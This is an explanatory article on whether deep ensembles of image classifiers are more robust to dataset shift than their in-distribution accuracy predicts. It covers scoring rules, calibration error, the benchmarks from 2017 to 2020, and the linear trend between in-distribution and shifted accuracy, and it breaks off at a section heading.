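# Are deep ensembles more robust to dataset shift than their in-distribution accuracy predicts?

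## Deep ensembles, dataset shift and the scores used to judge them

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that are trained separately on the same task and whose predicted probabilities are averaged. The networks discussed here are classifiers. Given an input, usually a photograph, a classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest one. Averaging several classifiers is an old way to improve accuracy and is common in machine-learning contests. Ensembles attracted a different kind of interest when they also seemed to perform well under dataset shift, which is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it has to classify later. Ordinary networks lose accuracy under shift and often still assign high probabilities to their wrong answers. But we would expect a better classifier to do better on most data, shifted or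 not, so ensembles may perform well under shift just because they are good classifiers, rather than because they have any special resilience.

### How members differ and how they combine

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, described the basic method, which is to train $M$ copies of one network architecture, five by default, each on the whole training set. The copies differ because each starts from its own random parameter values (the numbers that training adjusts) and goes through the data in its own random order. The order matters because training changes the parameters a little after each minibatch, a small group of examples. A network's training error has many separate low points in the space of parameters, and the members tend to finish in different ones, so they disagree on some inputs. The members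 don't depend on each other, so they can all train at once on separate machines.

An older way to make members differ is bagging, where each member trains on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. A resample of the original size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Their method also optionally included training on slightly perturbed inputs. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) used neither technique and trained members that differ only in initialization and minibatch order. They call such an ensemble homogeneous. A heterogeneous ensemble mixes architectures or training procedures, and an implicit ensemble is a single network altered to approximate several.

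At test time the ensemble's probability for a class is the plain mean of the members' probabilities for it:

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

where $p_k^{(m)}(x)$ is the probability that member $m$ assigns to class $k$ on input $x$. Here is an invented case with three members and three classes, for a photograph of a cat.

| | cat | dog | deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
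| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ensemble | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average gets the photograph right even though member 2 gets it wrong. Member 1 alone does better than the average, but nobody knows beforehand which member to trust on a given photograph.

Averaging also changes the confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. The members' confidences are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.6, while the ensemble's is 0.5. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the mean of its members' confidences, and it is lower whenever the members disagree about which class is most likely. Averaging therefore helps if the members are overconfident and can hurt if they are underconfident.

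### Test data from the same distribution and from others

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, such as a random part of a collection set aside before training, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of out-of-distribution input. Some, like a photograph of a cat in fog, still belong to one of the classes the network can choose from. Others belong to none of them, as when a network that can only choose among animals and vehicles is shown a picture of a house number. Accuracy can be measured only on the first kind, while on the second one can only check whether the network's confidence drops.

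Most of the research uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs, and the usual task has 1,000 classes.

The mildest shift comes from collecting a test set again. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new images, now called CIFAR-10.1, from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They followed the original labelling instructions and matched the mix of search keywords. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process for ImageNet with 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, creating ImageNet-V2. They aimed for no shift at all both times, but classifiers' accuracy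 still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones.

Keeping the classes but changing the source of the images produces a larger shift. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset that combines the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to the same size. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, only the ImageNet images are shifted. The full test split also includes 10,000 images from CIFAR-10's training set, so a test of shift should leave out the CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet images are noisier and less neatly centred than those from CIFAR-10. Their deer class also includes a few cows and goats, so label errors probably account for some of the drop in accuracy on CINIC-10.

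Synthetic corruptions allow more control. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of algorithmic corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C is its small-image counterpart. The graded severities let researchers measure how performance declines as the shift grows. The highest severity may be too harsh to test models usefully. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses these corruptions, omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

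None of these test sets came from actual use of a classifier. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in applications. For example, a model may have to detect tumours on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, or recognise animals in images from camera traps in new places. In some of the ten, the training and test data instead contain the same groups, and a model is scored on the group where it performs worst.

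### The scores

In what follows, $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability that a model, single or ensemble, assigns to class $k$ on test example $i$; $y_i$ is the true class, $\hat y_i$ the predicted one, and $n$ the number of test examples. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

Higher is better. Accuracy takes no account of confidence, so a lucky guess at 0.35 counts as much as a firm answer at 0.99.

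The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does take account of it. It looks at the probability on the true class and nothing else:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Lower is better, and zero means a probability of 1 on the right class every time. There is no upper limit. With ten classes, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores about 2.3, and a model that puts only 0.001 on the true class pays 6.9 for that one example. (Some works write the NLL as a sum instead of a mean, which makes it grow with the size of the test set.)

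The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\left(p_k(x_i) - \mathbf{1}[k = y_i]\right)^2$$

The Brier score is 0 for perfect predictions and 2 for complete confidence in a wrong class, so lower is again better. Abe and colleagues use this form. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide it by the number of classes, as do Ovadia and colleagues, so on CIFAR-10 their scores are ten times smaller for the same predictions. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one follows.

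In the cat example, the members' NLLs are 0.36, 1.20 and 0.69, with a mean of 0.75, and the ensemble's NLL is 0.69. The members' Brier scores are 0.14, 0.86 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.47, and the ensemble's is 0.38. The difference of 0.09 equals the variance of the members' predictions. On both measures, the ensemble scores better than the members' mean but worse than the best member.

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that no forecast does better in expectation than the true probabilities. NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Raising the probability on the true class from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the NLL of that example from 6.9 to 4.6 but barely changes its Brier score. A few such mistakes can dominate the average NLL, and a severe shift may make them more common.

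Both scores mix two things, how well a model tells the classes apart and how honest its probabilities are. Calibration is only the honesty part. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. To measure this over a whole test set, one sorts the predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ and compares the accuracy in each bin, $\text{acc}(B_s)$, with the average confidence in it, $\text{conf}(B_s)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

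$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{n}\left|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\right|$$

Zero means that confidence and accuracy agree in every bin, and a high value means that the confidences are misleading. Abe and colleagues also use the root of the expected squared calibration error (rESCE), which squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{rESCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{n}\left(\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\right)^2}$$

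It reads the same way as ECE but gives large gaps more weight, and its square is close to the calibration term in a standard decomposition of the Brier score. Neither number shows the direction of the error. For that, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, drop the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{n}\left(\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\right)$$

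This signed error is negative when the model is mostly overconfident and positive when it is mostly underconfident. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 65 are right. The gaps, accuracy minus confidence, are −0.10 and +0.05. The ECE is 0.075, the rESCE 0.079 and the signed error −0.025. The signed error is small partly because the two gaps have opposite signs and offset each other. Seligmann and colleagues found that this cancellation rarely matters in practice, because most models are consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident on nearly all their predictions, but they also report the ordinary ECE.

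All three calibration errors can be low for a useless model. A model that ignores its input and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. The value also depends on where the bin edges are placed. A low ECE is therefore a good sign only together with a decent accuracy, NLL or Brier score.

Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one, and the deep network was more accurate but far too confident. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. How well calibrated an ensemble looks will therefore depend a good deal on which single networks it is compared with.

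### Two things to compare an ensemble with

In another invented example, one network scores 93% on in-distribution images and 84% on shifted ones, while an ensemble of five such networks scores 94.5% and 87%. The ensemble gains 1.5 points on in-distribution images and 3 points on shifted ones. This is the right comparison for someone who already has the one network and is deciding whether to train four more, which is worthwhile if the computing budget allows it. The larger gain under shift does not by itself show that averaging makes networks robust.

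The ensemble's 3-point gain on the shifted images doesn't show that averaging itself improves robustness, because the ensemble is also more accurate on in-distribution data. Testing that requires a single model, usually a larger one, that matches the ensemble's 94.5% in-distribution accuracy. If this model also scores 87% on the shifted images, in-distribution accuracy accounts for the ensemble's whole gain. If it scores 85.5%, averaging has added 1.5 points that in-distribution accuracy doesn't account for.

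Abe and colleagues report a real example of such a match. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common mid-sized design, reached 94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, while a single network of a wider design averaged 94.28% and 86.26%. The results are nearly identical, but one pair is weak evidence. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so an accuracy near 86% has an uncertainty of roughly 1.5 points either way from chance alone, which could obscure a modest advantage for the ensemble. It is more reliable to compare the ensemble with the trend across many single models, and researchers call accuracy above that trend effective robustness.

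The ensemble and the single network must also be matched on the score being compared. Even with equal accuracy, they may differ in NLL on in-distribution data, because averaging changes the confidences as well as the predictions. If the ensemble's NLL is already lower there, a lower NLL under shift is unsurprising. Abe and colleagues therefore compare accuracy on in-distribution data with accuracy on shifted data, and do the same for NLL and Brier score.

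## How benchmarks gave ensembles a reputation for robustness, 2017 to 2020

The reputation began with comparisons between ensembles and Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed setting, and its prediction is an average over that distribution. Computing the distribution exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it, often with Monte Carlo dropout (MC-dropout). Ordinary dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. MC-dropout keeps doing this at test time, runs each input through the network several times and averages the resulting probabilities.

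### Images from unknown classes

In a NeurIPS 2017 paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with MC-dropout on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Ensembles had lower error, NLL and Brier score when they had as many networks as MC-dropout had forward passes. On ImageNet, the team had only enough computing power to test ensembles. The error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, while NLL fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and 0.79. These images were in-distribution, so a five-network ensemble was already about three percentage points more accurate than a single network before any shift.

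The shift tests used inputs that belonged to none of the known classes. Networks trained on digits were tested on letters, networks trained on house numbers on CIFAR-10 images, and networks trained on ImageNet's dogs on its other categories. The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Adding ensemble members raised entropy on the letters much faster than adding dropout passes did, and MC-dropout still assigned almost all the probability to one class for some letters.

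They then mixed digits and letters and kept only predictions above a confidence threshold, counting every letter as an error. MC-dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, and they described ensembles as "significantly more robust". Robustness here means low confidence on inputs that a network can't classify. The test doesn't measure how many shifted images of known classes an ensemble gets right, or how its lead changes as a shift grows.

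### Corrupted images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, built ensembles of ten, and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five intensities each. They compared the ensembles with other methods, including a single network, MC-dropout and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which fits a simple distribution over the parameters during training. They also tested versions of dropout and SVI that treat only the last layer as uncertain, and temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's outputs by one constant chosen on held-out in-distribution data. This rescaling changes the network's confidence but not its predicted classes.

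Every method lost accuracy and calibration as the corruption increased. Ensembles were the most accurate under shift on both datasets. Their ECE was about the same as other methods' under mild corruption and lower under heavy corruption. Ovadia and colleagues only plot accuracy by intensity, but they tabulate the other scores across the 80 combinations of corruption and intensity. A quarter of the combinations score above the upper quartile in the table below, so that quartile roughly represents harsh corruption.

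| Data and score | Model | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier | Single network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| | Ensemble | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | Single network | 0.578 | 1.120 | 2.356 |
| | Ensemble | 0.342 | 0.653 | 1.543 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, Brier | Single network | 0.553 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
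| | Ensemble | 0.503 | 0.667 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet, NLL | Single network | 1.859 | 2.912 | 4.305 |
| | Ensemble | 1.621 | 2.446 | 3.661 |
| ImageNet, ECE | Single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

(The original lists the CIFAR-10 NLL quartiles in reverse, evidently a labelling slip. The Brier scores must also be on the undivided scale, despite the formula in the paper, because dividing by ten classes would cap them at 0.2.)

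The gap widens from left to right on every score. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble's Brier advantage grows from 0.078 to 0.175, and its ECE advantage from 0.026 to 0.178. This is the main numerical basis for the view that ensembles help most on the least familiar data.

However, the ensemble's proportional advantage in Brier score does not grow. On CIFAR-10 its score is 32% lower than the single network's at the lower quartile and 23% lower at the upper one, and on ImageNet it is about 9% lower at all three points. A constant proportional advantage produces a growing absolute gap even if the ensemble is no more resilient to shift. For example, a model that makes a tenth fewer mistakes than another has an error rate 1 point lower when the other's is 10% and 5 points lower when it is 50%. The ECE figures are harder to explain this way, because the ensemble cuts ECE on CIFAR-10 by 46% at the lower quartile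 and by 62% at the upper one.

Temperature scaling and dropout were well calibrated until the corruption became severe. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, their ECEs of 0.022 and 0.021 were lower than the ensemble's 0.031. At the upper quartile, their ECEs were 0.180 and 0.174, against 0.110 for the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better accuracy and calibration on in-distribution data usually don't carry over to better calibration under shift. If that is right, an ensemble's good in-distribution scores don't explain its good calibration on corrupted images.

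Their other experiments also mostly favoured ensembles. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, SVI had the worst accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. They also tested models that predict clicks on online ads, shifting the data by replacing category values at random. Ensembles did best over most of the range, but dropout had the better Brier score once the chance of replacement exceeded 60%. The ensemble's median ECE on this task was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097, although its NLL was much lower. In a genomics test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 classes they had never seen. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

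Ovadia and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles seem to perform best on most measures and to "be more robust to dataset shift". They also found that an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit, though ensembles kept improving up to 50 members.

### From synthetic streets to real ones

Corruptions are artificial, and a self-driving car faces other kinds of shift. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (released in 2019, published in 2020), Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. One task was to label every pixel as road, car, pavement and so on. The other was to use a camera image and sparse laser measurements to estimate the distance at every pixel.

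The researchers compared ensembles with MC-dropout, using as many dropout passes as ensemble members, up to 16 for labelling and 32 for distance. They trained 26 networks for labelling and 33 for distance, enough to build several different ensembles of most sizes and measure how much the results varied by chance. Ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates on both tasks. For distance, calibration improved with more ensemble members but worsened with more dropout passes. For labelling, the ensemble's expected calibration error dropped sharply and then levelled off, while its predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. MC-dropout stayed somewhat overconfident. The researchers recommended ensembling as the "new go-to method" for this kind of uncertainty estimation.

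This shift is more realistic than added noise or blur, but the experiment tests only one strength of it, so it can't show whether the ensemble's lead grows as the shift gets stronger. Gustafsson and colleagues also plot scores only for the real scenes, so readers can't tell how much better the ensembles already were on synthetic scenes like those in the training data.

### Disagreement as the explanation

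Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already noticed that their digit networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters unlike any digit. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) built on this observation to explain why ensembles do well under shift. Training data constrain what networks predict on familiar inputs, so the members agree there and their average stays confident. On unfamiliar inputs the members disagree. Because they don't all make the same mistake, averaging their predictions spreads the probability over several classes and can partly cancel their individual mistakes.

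The explanation depends on ensemble members differing enough, so Fort and colleagues measured how much networks differ when they are trained from different random starting parameters. They compared these networks with snapshots from a single training run, and with variants of one trained network made using dropout, random steps in parameter space or Gaussian noise. Some of these variants had parameters far from the original network's but predicted almost the same labels. Independently trained networks of similar accuracy disagreed much more. Fort and colleagues explain this difference by arguing that an approximate Bayesian method usually explores the area around one low point of the training error, while each ensemble member finds its own low point.

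To see what happens under shift, they took five networks or variants from each method and computed how far their predictions lie from their average:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k} p_k^{(m)}(x)\,\log\frac{p_k^{(m)}(x)}{\bar p_k(x)}$$

This quantity, a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when all members give identical probabilities. On CIFAR-10-C it was highest for independently trained networks, whose lead over the other methods was larger under corruption. On images of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, it was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.155 for random steps, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two kinds of Gaussian variant. Fort and colleagues concluded that this difference explains why ensembles outperformed the other methods in the 2019 benchmark.

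It is good evidence about those other methods. Dropout and Gaussian noise produce near-copies of one network, and averaging near-copies can't correct much. Larger disagreement also explains why the gap between an ensemble and its own members grows. The ensemble's Brier score is better than its members' average score by the variance of their predictions, as in the cat example, so the gap must widen if the members disagree more on corrupted images.

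But disagreement also rises because networks become less accurate. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time can give different labels on at most 10% of images, while two that are each right half the time can differ on all of them. Fort and colleagues corrected for this on ordinary test images by dividing the rate of disagreement by the error rate, but they did not correct the divergence they used under shift. Some of the growth in that divergence may therefore reflect harder images, which a more accurate single network would also handle better.

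Independently trained networks also vary less than they could. Fort and colleagues derived how often two networks' predictions would differ if their mistakes were unrelated. For two ten-class networks with 90% accuracy, the formula gives about 19% of images. The predictions of real pairs differed less often than the formula gives, so members of an ensemble share many of their mistakes even when they have only the training data and architecture in common.

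### What the comparisons left open

All of these benchmarks compared an ensemble with a single network of the same architecture, with other ways of estimating uncertainty, or with both. None held in-distribution accuracy fixed, so the results can't show whether ensembles are more robust than that accuracy predicts. Ensembling can itself raise in-distribution accuracy substantially. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a three-point gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

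Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's advantage came from having more parameters. They doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in their CIFAR-10 networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium to high corruption. This is evidence against the idea that any larger network would do as well as an ensemble. But the test was limited, because doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the parameters, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. They also didn't require the wider network to match the ensemble's performance on in-distribution images. Abe and colleagues added that control in 2022, and tests on the application datasets in WILDS also came after these benchmarks.

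The older kind of comparison remains common. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) call deep ensembles the "gold standard for accuracy and calibration" and use them as the benchmark for a method that needs less computation because it merges several trimmed copies of one network. Their ensemble of three vision transformers, a newer type of image network, has 82.19% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, against 80.67% for a single one. With a threshold that accepts 95% of images from known classes, the ensemble also wrongly accepts fewer images from unknown classes, 46.9% against 50.3%. The main comparison includes many efficient ensembles and trimmed networks, but no larger single network that matches the deep ensemble's accuracy.

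Their results on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, are less favourable to the ensemble. They measured how often a model gives a known image higher confidence than an unknown one. The figure was 86.1% for the deep ensemble and 88.8% for a single trimmed transformer, even though the transformer was about two points less accurate on ordinary images. The explanation based on disagreement nevertheless remains standard. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats Fort and colleagues' account of members settling in separate low points, and lists Abe and colleagues' work among its cautions about the "gold-standard narrative".

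## The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, 2018 to 2021

Recht and colleagues tested existing classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which are re-collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and found that accuracy dropped. When each classifier's accuracy on the new test set is plotted against its accuracy on the old one, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line, well below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. This line shows what in-distribution accuracy predicts, so we can use it to judge whether an ensemble is more robust than predicted. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) cites similar results for re-collected sets of handwritten digits and reading-comprehension questions.

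Older theory gave no reason to expect anything so regular. It limits the difference between a model's two accuracies by a measure of distance between the two distributions:

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ the training distribution and $D'$ the shifted one. The inequality allows two models with 90% in-distribution accuracy to differ widely in accuracy under shift, but on the re-collected test sets such models have nearly the same accuracy as each other.

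### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the linear trend as a baseline. They tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness, under 213 conditions. Ranking models by shifted accuracy alone rewards them for being good classifiers in general, which the paper illustrates with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second gets slightly more shifted images right, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

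Their solution is to ask what a typical model with the same standard accuracy would score. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ the function that predicts the second from the first. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy under shift:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

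To estimate $\beta$, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracies of the 78 standard models in their collection, which were trained only on the ordinary ImageNet training data, without any robustness technique. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

Relative robustness compares a model $f'$ that uses some technique with the model $f$ it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

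Here, $f$ is a single network and $f'$ is an ensemble of such networks. The benchmarks from 2017 to 2020 mostly measured this second kind of difference, though often in NLL or Brier score instead of accuracy.

A useful technique should improve both relative and effective robustness. A model can have positive relative robustness just because it is a better classifier, and it can have positive effective robustness even if nobody would want to use it. Taori and colleagues found examples of the second problem using short runs of video frames that look alike to people, scoring each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test and 4.9 on another. But for those with the ResNet-50 design, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. They had lost so much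 ordinary accuracy that the linear trend predicted even worse results for them, and switching to one of these models would usually mean getting more of the hard frames wrong.

The line fitted most of the natural shifts well. Its $r^2$, the share of the variation between models that it explains, was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2. It was 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, and also 0.95 on single frames from one of the video sets. It was 0.83 on the other video set, and Taori and colleagues suspect that that set's categories match ImageNet's poorly. Changing a network's architecture mostly moved it along the line, as did most robustness techniques. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more varied data.

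The trend line had a bend on one test set, ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply with in-distribution accuracy. Extending the flat part of the curve would make any model slightly better than ResNet-50, including an ensemble of ResNet-50s, seem unusually robust, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend.

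### How Miller and colleagues fitted the lines

Up to this point the evidence came mainly from re-collected test sets and from ImageNet. Miller and colleagues checked many more shifts and kinds of model, with over 3,000 trained models in all. For each pair of distributions, they did the following:

1. They trained many models on in-distribution data, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimization algorithm. Besides neural networks, the models included older methods such as nearest neighbours, kernel machines and random forests.
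2. They measured each model's accuracy on an in-distribution test set and on a shifted one.
3. They applied the probit transform to both accuracies.
4. They plotted the transformed accuracies against each other and fitted a line.

The probit transform is $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in ordinary percentages has to stop or bend somewhere, whereas the transformed scale has no upper or lower limit. The transform also stretches the scale near the ends. The step from 95% to 96% is 0.106 on the probit scale, about four times the step from 50% to 51%. The logit scale that Taori and colleagues used has a similar effect, and Miller and colleagues found that either scale gives clearly straighter trends than raw percentages.

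The fitted line has a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + b$$

Here are the fits for shifts that Miller and colleagues list as having a trend:

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
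| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New camera traps, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New camera traps, other models | 0.536 | 63 |

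(CIFAR-10.2 is another re-collected test set, and STL-10 is a separate collection with compatible classes. YCB-Objects is a task of estimating the pose of computer-rendered objects. FMoW-WILDS consists of satellite images.)

Miller and colleagues also varied the size and training settings of the CIFAR-10 models, tested them after every epoch, and trained them on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the training images. In each comparison, accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 followed the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Models trained on very little data were much less accurate on both test sets, but their CIFAR-10.2 accuracy was still what the line predicts.

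Because the models range from poor to excellent, a line can have an $R^2$ of 0.99 and still miss a particular model's out-of-distribution accuracy by a percentage point. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained in the ordinary way on in-distribution data lies within one percentage point of the line. An ensemble often gains only one to three points over its members, so an effective robustness of half a point could matter in practice but be too small to distinguish from the usual scatter.

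Later researchers have used a similar margin. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) describes an experiment on vision transformers with a preset threshold of one percentage point of effective robustness. The researchers altered a structural property of the networks' attention by graded amounts and compared models at matched accuracy. Effective robustness did not follow the structural change.

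### What a line predicts for an ensemble

Suppose the linear trend for a shift has a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0 on the probit scale. A single model has 95% in-distribution accuracy, which is 1.645 on that scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 87.5% under shift. For an ensemble with 96% in-distribution accuracy, the probit value is 1.751, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.225, or a predicted accuracy of 89.0%.

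The ensemble's effective robustness is zero because its accuracy under shift is exactly what the line predicts for any model with 96% in-distribution accuracy. It is 1 point ahead of the single model in-distribution and 1.5 points ahead under shift, and it loses 7 points to the shift while the single model loses 7.5, but neither difference shows extra robustness. To have any effective robustness, the ensemble would have to score above 89.0% under shift. At 91%, its effective robustness would be 2 points and its relative robustness 3.5.

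Other lines give different gaps for the same two models (the gains are computed before rounding):

| Slope | Intercept | Single model (95%) | Ensemble (96%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 87.5% | 89.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | −2.0 | 19.8% | 21.9% | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 68.9% | 70.0% | 1.1 |

In the second row the shift is much harsher, and the ensemble's gain nearly doubles while the ensemble stays exactly on the line. This happens because a fixed step on the probit scale corresponds to more percentage points near 50% accuracy than near 90%. In the third row, accuracy is far below 50% and the gain shrinks again. In the fourth row, a harsher shift flattens the line instead of lowering it, and the gain is smaller than under the mild shift. A gain that grows with severity is therefore compatible with zero effective robustness, but the linear trend alone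 doesn't imply that the gain will grow. We need to fit a line to single models at each severity to tell which case applies, and the 2019 benchmark of corrupted images did not include such fits.

Effective robustness can be misleading. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a CIFAR-10 model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the trend. If the single model in the second row guessed at random on half the images, assuming ten classes, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 52.5% in distribution and from 63.7% to 36.9% under shift. The line predicts only 22.5% under shift for a model with 52.5% in-distribution accuracy, so the model's effective robustness would be about 14 points, while its relative robustness would be about −27 points. They knew of no useful model trained only on in-distribution data that departs substantially from the trend on shifts where the trend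 is strong, but they had no precise definition of "useful" that would exclude such tricks.

### Shifts without a reliable trend

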